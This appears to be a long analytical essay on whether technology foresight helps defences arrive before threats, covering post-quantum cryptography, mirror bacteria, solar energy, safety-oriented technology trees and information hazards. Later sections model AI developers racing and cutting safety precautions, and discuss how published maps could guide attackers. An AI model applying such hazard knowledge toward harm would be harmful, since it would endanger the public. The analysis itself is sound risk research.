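Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 10 years, needs 8 years to replace its codes, and expects a machine that can break the current codes in 15 years. The secrecy and replacement periods add up to 18 years, so the hospital is 3 years short. A record sent in year 4 is safe because it only has to stay secret until year 14, but one sent in year 7 under the old codes has to stay secret until year 17, two years after an attacker can read it. Everything the hospital sends between year 5 and year 8 is at risk if somebody has recorded it.

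The result would be the same even if the new code had existed for decades. Under the arrival rule, putting the code into use is a separate node with its own duration, and here that node accounts for the delay. The hospital could close the gap by finishing in 5 years instead of 8, or could have avoided it by starting 3 years ago. Mosca's inequality also shows that a defence against spying on stored messages has to arrive well before the threat. If both arrive on the same day, the attacker can still read ten years of records that were supposed to be secret.

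Signatures are usually less urgent, because nobody can forge one until the machine exists. That makes *x* zero, and with the other figures unchanged the hospital has 7 years to spare. The exception is equipment with a signature-checking key built into the hardware. A device used for 20 years with a key nobody can change will be vulnerable for its last 5 years, however quickly its owner updates everything else. The NSA, the US agency responsible for codes and codebreaking, warns that such equipment may need expensive replacement (NSA, 2026).

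### The threat keeps getting closer on paper

Researchers can bring the threat closer without building anything, by finding ways to run Shor's algorithm on a smaller quantum computer. The table gives some published estimates of how many physical qubits are needed. RSA-2048 is the common version of RSA that uses 2,048-bit numbers.

| Estimate | Code attacked | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
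| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Londe, 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 23,000 "cat" qubits | 3.14 days |

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate nearly 20 times lower than earlier ones for the same kind of hardware. The last row isn't directly comparable with the others. Cat qubits are designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of error, and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Londe, 2026) assumes that this kind happens about once in a hundred years. If it happens about once an hour, the machine needs around 45,000 qubits. Alice & Bob, a company trying to build such machines, presents the result as its own in *Our estimate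 for factoring RSA-2048 with cat qubits* (2026).

In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025), Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits needed by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about hardware. Other researchers then changed those assumptions, and *Brace for impact* (2025) lists one design with fewer than 100,000 qubits and another with about 13,000 atoms, though the second would take days to run.

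If the best machine had 2,000 usable qubits today and the number doubled every year (an invented rate), it would reach 20 million in about 13 years, 1 million in 9, and 100,000 in under 6. Lowering the estimate of qubits needed from 20 million to 1 million would bring the threat forward by more than four years. If the hospital's 15-year forecast had been based on the older estimate, its shortfall would grow from 3 years to about 7. Real progress also depends on the quality of the qubits and how well they work together, so nobody can calculate the date this simply.

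Gidney didn't expect a large enough machine by 2030 but still recommended phasing out vulnerable systems after that year, explaining, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

### How far the replacement has got

Governments now have deadlines close to that recommendation. An executive order of June 2026 requires US federal agencies to protect their most important systems with the new methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030, and with the new signatures by the end of 2031 (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). Agencies have until 2035 to finish the rest (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives 2030 for the whole transition, but 2035 fits NIST's final timetable of October 2026, under which NIST will stop allowing the vulnerable methods after that year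 (EconoTimes, 2026, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*).

Purchasing rules start sooner. From 1 January 2027, new equipment sold for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant codes. Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK have set milestones between 2028 and 2030, and Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare plan to finish replacing their own codes by 2029.

*MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) summarises a review by MITRE, a US research organisation, which found that suppliers were already shipping the new methods for agreeing on keys but lagged on signatures. Żarski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own tests: organisations can change how they agree on keys now with little difficulty, while signatures and slow radio links remain difficult. Changing key agreement first makes sense for most data, because it stops attackers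 from storing today's messages and reading them later. It is a bad order for equipment with keys that nobody can change, since every such device sold with an old signature method is stuck with it.

### AI adds other routes to the threat

Better mathematics, like a quantum computer, could break a code, and in 2026 AI systems began to find it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a signature method in NIST's competition for additions to its standards. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000, supervised by a person who wasn't an expert on lattices. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times less. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic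 published the result. The competition had served its purpose, because the weakness was found while nobody was using HAWK to protect real data.

The next result concerned codes that people do use. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack, found by its unreleased models, on the two lattice standards. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers noted the attack would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic was somewhat less confident in the standards over the long run.

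Two days later, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their replacements immediately, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some codes in current use. It didn't name the companies or the codes. Matishak and Martin note that it was unclear whether the NSA was referring to Anthropic's lattice result, and that its guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. The NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts had seen no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption. So AI has removed one candidate and made officials more anxious to finish, but it hasn't publicly broken any code that protects data today.

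These discoveries do change which protective work is most useful. If the new codes might also fail, organisations need to be able to replace any code quickly, which engineers call cryptographic agility. If the hospital could replace its codes in one year instead of eight, its sum would be 10 + 1 = 11, so it would have 4 years to spare instead of being 3 short. It would also be better prepared for the next failure. Engineers have to design for agility early, because a device needs enough memory and processing power for codes that don't exist yet. NIST also allows sensitive systems to combine an old code with a new one, which takes more computing but means an attacker has to break both.

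### What got companies to move

Cryptographers would have had no reason to replace RSA if Shor's algorithm hadn't shown that a quantum computer could break it. But the algorithm was public for 22 years before NIST's competition, and most companies changed nothing in that time. They had sensible reasons to wait, because a quantum computer able to break RSA looked very distant and a new encryption method is useless unless the computer at the other end uses it too. NIST solved the second problem by choosing a few methods for everyone. Within about a year of the first standards, according to Żarski and colleagues, developers could use the new methods in major software such as OpenSSH, OpenSSL and Java.

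Bitcoin's users face the same threat and can use the same kinds of defence, but no agency can tell them to. Any change needs broad agreement among the people who run the network. The new signatures take up more space than the old ones, and Babbush and colleagues point out that past proposals to make Bitcoin handle more data led to splits. An ordinary upgrade can't protect every coin. Up to 2.3 million bitcoins are vulnerable and dormant, in many cases probably because their owners have lost the keys needed to move them to a safer address. A few smaller networks, including Algorand and Solana, have begun to experiment with the new codes.

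The comparison is imperfect because Bitcoin is also harder to upgrade for technical reasons. But it suggests that a system can stay unprotected for years, despite a public warning and a finished defence, if nobody has the authority to set a date for adopting that defence.

### Mirror bacteria, a threat that nobody has built

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known organisms use the same form for their main building blocks, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite one. Nobody has made such an organism, and for years a few researchers regarded it as an interesting long-term goal.

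In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages on feasibility and risk. They judged that creating mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major advances. They also concluded that immune systems might fail to recognise the bacteria, because immune defences depend heavily on the shapes of molecules, and that the natural enemies of ordinary bacteria might fail to control them. In the worst case, mirror bacteria could spread irreversibly across much of the world, infecting people, animals and plants.

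The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria or fund attempts to do so unless strong evidence emerged that the danger was much smaller than it seemed. One of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped after studying the risks. This is direct evidence that foresight changed what somebody was building, but not that it has prevented mirror bacteria, which would not exist yet even without the warning.

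Institutions have mostly responded with discussion and advice. Some of the people involved set up a charity, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, and researchers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss the subject. That year, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, but none of these responses is legally binding.

The hardest question in these discussions is how far back along the chain of prerequisites a limit should go. Individual mirror-image molecules can't reproduce, and some could make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A limit on only the finished organism would leave that work alone, but it would also let people get steadily closer to making the organism. An earlier limit would give more protection but block more of the useful research. This is the problem of shared prerequisites again, and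 here a detailed public map of them could also help somebody who wanted to make the organism.

Sandberg's survey of bans gives some reasons for optimism. Bans on human reproductive cloning seem to have held because hardly anyone wants the technology, and there is little demand for mirror bacteria either. He also finds that bans affect research more than they affect established technologies, because scientists usually work in the open and depend on funding and reputation. States have also occasionally acted in advance. When they banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, the Red Cross said it was the first time since 1868 that they had banned a militarily interesting weapon before anyone used it in battle.

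Other examples in the survey are less encouraging. In 1996, the US Congress stopped federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, but private funders continued and some states later paid for the work themselves. So a refusal by most funders may not be enough to stop research. Mirror bacteria are difficult to make now, but the restraint may weaken as better general biology tools make the work cheaper and harder to monitor.

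In this case restraint came first, and there is still no full defence. The 2024 report considered possible countermeasures but expressed doubt that they could protect wild plants and animals on a large scale. Some of the final tests of a defence might also require the organism itself, which would create the danger the tests were meant to prevent. The extra years will shorten the exposure window only if people use them to prepare detection and treatment by safer means. If no adequate defence is possible, preventing the threat is the only protection.

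### Clean energy, a substitute that came late

Low-emission energy, which Sandbrink and colleagues took as their model, shows that people can speed up a substitute, but not that they can get it into use before the technology it replaces.

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal could warm the Earth, although he thought this would take many centuries and might be pleasant. In 1979, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise temperatures by about 1.5 to 4.5°C. Bell Labs had already demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954. So both the warning and an early form of a substitute for coal were available decades before most countries did much about either.

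Solar power was at first far too expensive for ordinary use. Its first important customers were satellite builders, who had few other ways to get power in orbit. The 1973 oil crisis then led several governments to fund solar research, mainly for energy security. Climate became a stronger motive later. In 2000, Germany guaranteed owners of new solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for about 20 years, at first roughly 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, many times the wholesale price. Chinese manufacturers expanded greatly to meet demand from Germany and other countries with subsidies.

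These purchases mattered because the price of panels fell by 20 per cent with each doubling of total production. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price by 89 per cent, but they require total production to grow 1,024-fold. Most of the benefit goes to later buyers, so a household or company has little reason to buy the early, expensive panels without a subsidy. Publicly funded research and cheaper silicon also lowered the price, so the entire fall can't be attributed to purchases.

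By 2020, the best solar projects were producing some of the cheapest electricity in history, according to the International Energy Agency. But people have released more than half of all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since 1990, after governments had received clear scientific warnings. Much of it will stay in the air for centuries, so a cheap substitute can limit further warming but can't quickly reverse past warming. Fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy, partly because power stations, vehicles and factories last for decades, and partly because solar power needs storage or other sources at night.

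A map of prerequisites does not explain a delay this long. Engineers had a working cell, and much of what they still needed was experience in making cells cheaply, which they could get only by making a lot of them. If governments had bought solar panels on Germany's scale in the 1980s, the price would probably have fallen earlier, though it is hard to say by how many years. A funder who looked only for missing inventions would have overlooked the most useful thing to pay for, which was large orders of panels.

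### Why the results differed

The table compares the cases on the conditions that seem most likely to explain their results.

| | Encryption | Mirror bacteria | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the threat in use when the warning came? | No | No | Yes, worldwide |
| Lead time | At least 32 years | Probably a decade or more | None |
| Private demand | Strong for the defence | Very weak for the threat | Weak for the substitute until it was cheap |
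| Body able to set standards | NIST, for most users | None with worldwide authority | National governments |

Lead time helped, but people wasted a lot of it. Cryptographers had more than three decades and may still run out of time, because most of the work to replace codes began near the end. In energy, the warning came after whole economies had come to depend on the source of the threat, so even an excellent substitute had to compete with existing equipment. In the case of mirror bacteria, biologists acted when only a few people had anything to lose by stopping. This is the most encouraging example for people who hope to influence decisions easily by mapping technologies, but its outcome is also the least certain.

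The cases also show that demand for the defence and demand for the harmful technology can both matter. Banks and software companies want to keep their own secrets, so they will pay for better encryption once they know which kind to buy. Hardly anyone would pay for a defence against mirror bacteria today, but restraint is fairly easy because hardly anyone wants the bacteria. Energy was the worst case, because demand for the harmful technology was enormous and buyers had no private reason to pay extra for the substitute. Governments had to create demand for the substitute, and it improved quickly once they did.

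A standards body is most useful when people are willing to act but need to act in the same way. NIST could get companies to adopt the same codes. A similar agency could have written excellent standards for solar panels in 1980, but the panels would still have been unaffordable. For mirror bacteria, an agreed limit on research could help funders in different countries refuse the same projects, but someone would still have to deal with any laboratory that ignored the limit.

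Three famous cases can't show how often foresight works. They leave out threats that people foresaw but ignored until the details were forgotten, and predicted threats that never arrived, where the money spent on defences was wasted. None of the three began with a published technology tree. Cryptographers had one clear dependency, biologists had a long assessment of a single organism, and energy planners had a relationship between price and production. A technology tree meant to speed up a defence should therefore include how many years the defence will take to put into use and who can make people start. In the encryption case, those two entries would have been more useful after 1994 than a longer list of possible codes.

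## What have maps drawn for safety achieved so far?

People have used the few maps drawn with safety in mind, and one list of proposed projects has led to grants, a new fund and draft laws. Nobody has shown that any of them changed which technology arrived first. Most would be poor tools for changing that order, because they group related work without showing how long each step will take or which steps have to wait for others.

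### Foresight's first trees

In 2022, the Foresight Institute published prototype trees, built largely from expert interviews, for five fields: longevity, molecular machines, brain-computer interfaces, secure computing and asteroid mining (Foresight Institute, *2022 Progress Report & 2023 Plans*, 2022). Each tree showed a desired path through its field, the main laboratories and companies, and the outstanding challenges, so that newcomers and funders could see where to join in.

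Allison Duettmann, the Foresight Institute's president, argued that such trees would make risk-reducing technologies more visible, and so easier to fund. But the prototypes didn't mark risks. Foresight planned to add "differential technology nodes" in 2023, which would show the dangers along each path and ways to reduce them. One sample path on Foresight's *Tech Tree* page involves making "super greenhouse gases" from carbon and fluorine to warm another planet. One of the planned nodes could record that these gases would do serious harm if people released enough of them on Earth.

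*Foresight Tech Trees* (Duettmann, 2022) describes the tech tree concept as "a graphical wikipedia" that shows ideas and the relationships between them. That is useful, but encyclopedia links connect related subjects without implying that one has to exist before the other.

### The secure AI tree

In June 2025, Foresight launched a more developed tree about secure AI in a "multipolar" world, meaning one with many AI systems and no single dominant one. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, paid for it, and the AI researcher Linda Petrini built it. Foresight Institute gives it five goals:

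- a cooperative AI ecosystem
- AI collaboration that preserves privacy
- secure and robust AI
- transparent and verifiable AI
- aligned AI agents, meaning agents that act as people intend

Each goal branches into the technical capabilities it requires, then into the challenges that limit those capabilities, and then into possible solutions. The tree also lists the laboratories, companies and projects working on each part, and a chatbot can guide a user through a branch node by node.

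The branch on privacy includes two capabilities, secure multi-party computation and federated learning. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate something from their combined data without showing one another the data. Suppose three hospitals want to know how many patients with a rare disease they have in total. A hospital with 12 such patients splits that number into three random parts that add up to it, such as 40, −31 and 3. It keeps one part and sends one to each of the other hospitals, which do the same with their own numbers. Each hospital then adds up the three parts it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total number of patients, and no hospital has revealed its own figure.

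With federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of an AI model on its own records and shares only the changes to the model, but somebody who sees those changes can sometimes reconstruct parts of the records. One solution is to add the changes together using secure multi-party computation, so that nobody sees any single hospital's changes. A funder who wanted to support this work could find OpenMined, a non-profit, on the tree's list of those doing it.

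In this example, one capability solves a problem that another has. *It's Time to Harvest the Secure AI Tech Tree*, by OpenMined founder Andrew Trask, argues that this is typical. Trask praises the tree as one of the clearest and most complete taxonomies of the subject, but he points out that almost all its solutions combine ingredients from different branches, and that the tree leaves these combinations "unresolved". Many of the real prerequisites are likely to be in those combinations. He also asks what would give anyone an incentive to build the combined system, which cannot be determined from a technology tree.

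### Can anyone read an order from it?

A link from a goal to a capability may mean that the goal requires it, but Foresight's description doesn't distinguish goals that need all their linked capabilities from goals that need only one. This difference can reverse a funder's priorities. Suppose (with invented dates) that federated learning will be good enough in two years and secure multi-party computation in six. A funder should speed up secure computation if private collaboration needs both, but would probably gain nothing by doing so if either is enough.

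The description includes no dates or durations either, so nobody can calculate a critical path. The five goals are all things the mapmakers want, so there is no threat whose arrival users could compare with that of the goals.

A reader of Foresight's announcement on the forum LessWrong noticed the same gap and asked what would stop a developer from building dangerous AI outside the system. The reader added that any such plan has a time limit, because the computing power needed falls as algorithms improve. Someone else put the question to the tree's chatbot, which replied that no current scheme could guarantee preventing this without widespread surveillance or global control over computing power, models and researchers. A commenter objected that control over any one of the three would be enough. The chatbot's answer didn't address the time limit, which a funder would need to know to decide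 what to do first.

Coordination Network, which hosts the tree, marks the project "completed" on its *Foresight Tech Trees* page. AI moves fast, so a list of open challenges goes out of date quickly unless somebody maintains it.

### The Gap Map and the Launch Sequence

Convergent Research, an American non-profit, released its *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0* in April 2025 to speed up science in general, not safety in particular. The map links each research gap to "foundational capabilities" that could fill it, such as a tool or a dataset, and links each capability to relevant people, papers and funding programmes. It covers 20 fields and draws on hundreds of conversations with scientists and others. Convergent Research warns that the map is not a "prioritized roadmap" and hopes to add information about urgency later. Like the secure AI tree, it can help a funder find neglected work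 but doesn't show what to fund first.

In 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, published *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of project proposals, each written by an expert. Seven of the original 16 proposals were about security, including early detection of new pathogens and protecting AI models from theft by foreign governments. IFP says the security proposals aim to accelerate "defensive and verification technologies". The collection has no arrows showing which projects depend on others, so it is a priority list rather than a technology tree.

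In its January 2026 call for further proposals, IFP required each author to explain why market forces wouldn't solve the problem fast enough. This explanation, which the trees leave out, is a rough forecast of what will happen if nobody acts. A funder needs such a forecast to judge whether a grant would change anything.

### Who has used them, and where money has moved

It is easier to show that somebody uses a map than to show that it changed what people funded or worked on. Whether it changed which technology arrived first is hardest to show.

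People have used Foresight Institute's trees. In 2022, participants in one of its workshops voted the ageing of the extracellular matrix, the material that surrounds cells, the most underrated topic in longevity research. Three people then began planning a workshop on it, using the longevity tree as their starting point. But the topic came from the vote rather than the tree, and one of the three had led work on the tree. Foresight later reported that the trees were "used by multiple communities" to plan progress, but didn't name them. Trask's talk is better evidence that the secure AI tree has been used, because he examined it closely enough to find a weakness, although his own organisation appears on it.

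There is less evidence that the trees have influenced funding. Foresight launched a first round of bounties for open challenges in 2022, but the report that mentions them gives no results. Foresight announced the secure AI tree in a newsletter that also invited grant applications, and its *Secure AI* page shows the tree and the grants together, but neither links a grant to a specific node. The tree and the grants cover overlapping subjects, but Foresight had been offering grants for AI security, neurotechnology and multipolar AI since August 2023, almost two years before the tree came out. The funding most clearly linked to the trees is what donors gave Foresight to make more of them.

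Convergent has raised far more. It sets up focused research organisations, non-profit teams that work for a limited time on a tool or dataset that many scientists need. Marblestone and Gamick explain in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* that investors and industry have little incentive to make such tools widely accessible. Convergent reported raising more than $300 million over four years for ten projects, and has since put the total at almost $400 million. Convergent was founded in 2021, so most of that money probably came before the Gap Map was public. Convergent Research's *Scientific Roadmapping* says existing roadmaps helped its staff direct resources to promising projects. If so, mapping influenced where the money went, but the staff could have used the same maps without publishing them.

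The Launch Sequence has the best evidence of moving money. By January 2026, about five months after most of the proposals appeared, IFP listed these results:

- A proposal called X-Labs, about new ways to fund large research projects, inspired a billion-dollar National Science Foundation programme and a bill in Congress.
- A philanthropic fund based on another proposal will buy technical documents from biotech companies, to give AI systems data from failed drugs.
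- Legislators were drafting a bill based on a plan to check scientific results automatically.
- Herbie Bradley, who proposed removing a common type of security flaw from open-source software, received grants to explore founding a non-profit that would do it.

These claims are specific enough to check, but IFP is reporting on its own success and provided some of Bradley's grant money itself. It also lists authors who are "continuing to build" their projects, such as Simon Grimm, who works on pathogen detection at the Nucleic Acid Observatory. Their work may show that IFP picked capable authors, but it doesn't show that publication changed what they did.

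Only the last of the four results comes from the security half of the collection. The largest, X-Labs, is meant to speed up science in general, which may not help a defence arrive before the threat it counters. For example, if a threat is due in year 6 and its defence in year 8, cutting the time for every step by a fifth moves them to years 4.8 and 6.4. The exposure window shrinks from 2 years to 1.6, but the threat still arrives first, and 1.2 years earlier than it would have.

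| Map | Has somebody used it? | Has it moved money or people? | Has it changed which technology came first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight's 2022 trees | Yes, mostly people close to Foresight | Not shown, except money for more trees | Not shown |
| Secure AI tree | Yes, at least one outside expert | Not shown | Not shown |
| Gap Map | Probably, by Convergent's own staff | Possibly, but most of the money probably came earlier | Not shown |
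| Launch Sequence | Yes | Yes, by IFP's account | Not shown |

The last column is empty partly because the oldest of these maps is only four years old. The second column suggests that method matters too, since the project with the most to show does more than publish. IFP spends 8 to 14 weeks developing each accepted pitch into a plan, then introduces the author to funders and helps to find someone to lead the project. Convergent also matches funders with founders. Either organisation might have achieved much the same by sending its ideas privately to a few dozen people.

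### A test with some nodes held back

Mapmakers could measure the effect of publication by leaving it partly to chance.

1. Experts draw maps for many threats and their defences. For every node, they forecast how much funding it will receive and when it will arrive if nobody publishes the map. They give a sealed copy to an outside body.
2. The outside body pairs similar nodes, tosses a coin for each pair, and publishes one node from it.
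3. Some years later, assessors who don't know which nodes were public record the new grants, projects and technical progress for all of them.

The published nodes are chosen at random, so on average they aren't more promising than the unpublished ones. The forecasts also make the comparison more precise. If they account for half the variation in later funding, the test needs only about half as many nodes to measure an effect on funding with the same precision.

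It would still need a lot of them. Suppose that a share *p*₁ of unpublished nodes attract a new project within five years, and a share *p*₂ of published ones do. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, each group needs about

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

nodes. If publication raises the share from 20 to 33 per cent, about the same proportional increase as Kao found for company drug trials, each group needs about 170. With ten defensive nodes for each threat, that means maps of 34 threats. A collection of 16 proposals is far too small for anything but an enormous effect to show up.

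Spillovers can bias the result in either direction. For example, publication may only move projects from hidden nodes to published ones, as satellite images may have drawn gold explorers from one region to another, and the map would then look more effective than it is. Adding a group of fields in which nobody publishes any nodes would correct for this by showing how many projects the hidden nodes would have attracted without publication.

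The people who draw these maps often know the people who fund the work, so information could also leak between them, which would make publication look less effective than it is. Tom Kalil, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, has mentored Foresight's fellows, contributed to the Gap Map and advises the Launch Sequence. OpenMined is on the secure AI tree and its staff also wrote for the Launch Sequence, so a grant to OpenMined could be credited to both maps.

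Publishing or withholding the whole map for a threat would reduce leaks between neighbouring nodes and avoid giving readers an incomplete map. But nodes on the same map tend to succeed or fail together, so each node adds less information. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the number of threats needed rises from 34 to about 65.

Delay is the hardest problem. Grants can appear within months, but even if one in ten of those 65 threats arrived within a decade, researchers would have only six or seven cases for checking whether the defence came first. They would have to rely on an interim measure, such as whether independent forecasters shorten their estimates of the exposure window more for published maps than for hidden ones. Mapmakers may also be reluctant to hide work they believe in. They could agree to publish the hidden maps after three years, which is long enough to compare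 grants but not arrival dates.

IFP could run a smaller version of this test now, because it accepts pitches continuously. When it has more good ideas than it can develop, it could randomly assign each one to be published, shown privately to funders, both or neither. Collecting enough pitches would take several years, but the comparison would show how much of the effect comes from publishing an idea and how much from IFP's contacts with funders.

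## When can publishing a map increase the danger?

An accurate map can still do harm. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) uses the title term for risks that come from spreading true information. A published technology tree could show attackers how to build a threat, speed up work on a prerequisite that the threat and the defence share but that helps the threat more, or make rivals race each other. Each harm's severity depends on what the map contains and who can use it, so mapmakers can often reduce the danger without hiding everything.

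### Showing attackers the way

A map that shows funders which step is holding up a defence can also show attackers which step is holding up a weapon. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. Revealing one piece is less dangerous while many others are missing, and the most dangerous piece to reveal is the one hardest to find. The critical path to a threat is therefore one of the most dangerous things to publish, because it shows an attacker which piece to look for.

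Even a warning about a weapon can make others interested in it. According to Lewis and colleagues, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme, and Japan took the Western powers' renunciation of biological weapons as a sign that such weapons were useful.

A map can be hazardous even if every fact on it is already public, because it saves readers the work of finding the facts and connecting them. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked. As Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recount in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced the mechanism together and published it. The staff thought secrecy was keeping the public out of decisions about nuclear policy.

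Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to apply the research but not to discover it themselves. A state weapons programme probably knows the main steps already, and somebody with no training can't carry them out, so the biggest worry is small groups with some expertise. AI makes the danger harder to judge. It lets less skilled people do technical work, so more of them could use a map, but it can also make the map for them. Software like Jansen's can already trace prerequisites easily, so withholding a map of published research may not keep it from attackers for long.

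Expecting somebody else to publish doesn't justify publishing everything. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because everyone in a field could use it. They suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

The best reason to publish a route to a threat is that readers can use it to build a defence. This often works for software flaws, because programmers can fix them within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. It works badly when no cheap defence exists. For example, in 2003 a researcher explained how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

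In 2001, Australian researchers reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice, which raised the fear that somebody could alter smallpox in the same way. The report gave attackers an idea, but it also showed that vaccines might not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox. It may also have stopped other laboratories from making a similar virus without realising the danger.

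### Helping the threat more than the defence

Readers may speed up whatever they find useful on a map, including shared prerequisites that are holding up the threat but not the defence.

Some AI safety researchers faced a version of this problem after helping to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems using people's judgements of their answers. The method made the systems better behaved, but companies also used it to turn language models into products that people would pay for. The revenue may have funded faster development of the systems that worried the researchers. A public map could have a similar effect on a whole field, as the chip industry's roadmap may have done when it helped shorten the cycle between chip generations.

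Mapmakers can reduce this risk by directing readers to steps that only the defence needs, such as capability C in the earlier example. It is uncertain how long such a separation can last. Clancy quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024). Von Neumann thought that useful and harmful techniques were too close together for anyone to separate, and he expected attempts to keep military science secret to work for perhaps five years. Clancy replies that several years could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society.

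### Making rivals cut corners

Rivals may take fewer precautions once they learn how close they are to each other. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

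Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, each team considers the other's success as bad as a disaster.

The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|
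| 1.5 and 1.2 | 25% | 70% |
| 1.5 and 0.4 | 25% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety at half its capability. A team with a capability of 1.5 therefore chooses a safety of 0.75, whoever its rival is.

When capabilities are public, the leader has to stop its rival from overtaking. Suppose the rival's capability is 1.2 and the leader chooses a safety of 0.8, for a score of 0.7. The rival could beat that by cutting its safety to just under 0.5, and it would do so because it prefers a nearly even chance of success to letting the leader win. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.3, for a score of 1.2, which the rival can't beat even with no precautions. If the rival's capability is only 0.4, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

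Publishing capabilities thus leads teams that are far apart to compete less and teams that are close together to cut corners on safety. In this example, the second effect is larger on average. But Armstrong and colleagues note that the result can reverse when enmity is lower and capability matters less. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 1, the average risk is 42 per cent with public information and 56 per cent with private information.

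### When luck matters more

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, whereas real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore made a higher score improve a team's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. If a team's score is ahead by *k*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*mk*))

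Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead affects the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance if *m* is 1, 65 per cent if *m* is 6, and 99 per cent if *m* is 50.

A team benefits from cutting corners only if doing so improves its odds enough. Suppose two equal teams have an enmity of 1 and both take full precautions, so each has a 50 per cent chance of winning safely. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it gains a lead of 0.1. At an *m* of 1, this raises its chance of winning to 52 per cent, but its chance of winning without a disaster falls to 0.9 × 52, or about 47 per cent, so it stays safe. At an *m* of 6, its chance of winning without a disaster rises to 58 per cent, so it cuts corners, and its rival does the same. Solving the model for these two teams gives a safety level of 2/*m* when *m* is above 2. The risk of disaster is therefore zero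 at an *m* of 2, 50 per cent at 4, and 80 per cent at 10.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, in an example with an enmity of 0.9 and a *µ* of 1.44, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when *m* is above 6. High decisiveness makes public information more dangerous only when enmity is also high and the range of capabilities is wide.

Their historical examples support the model only partly. In October 1957, the Soviet satellite Sputnik showed Americans that they were slightly behind, and the United States hurried to launch its own four months later. Secrecy made the race for long-range missiles more dangerous. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of them by 1959, so the United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had four. According to the model,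 discovering such a large lead should have slowed the race, but the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965.

### What a technology tree tells rivals

These models concern knowledge of rivals' capabilities, which a technology tree need not include. A map reveals more about those capabilities if it names the organisations working on each node, as Foresight's *Tech Tree for Secure Multipolar AI* does, and especially if it reports their progress. Publishing this information probably does little harm for protective nodes, where one laboratory's success benefits the others, but it could be dangerous for nodes that lead to a weapon.

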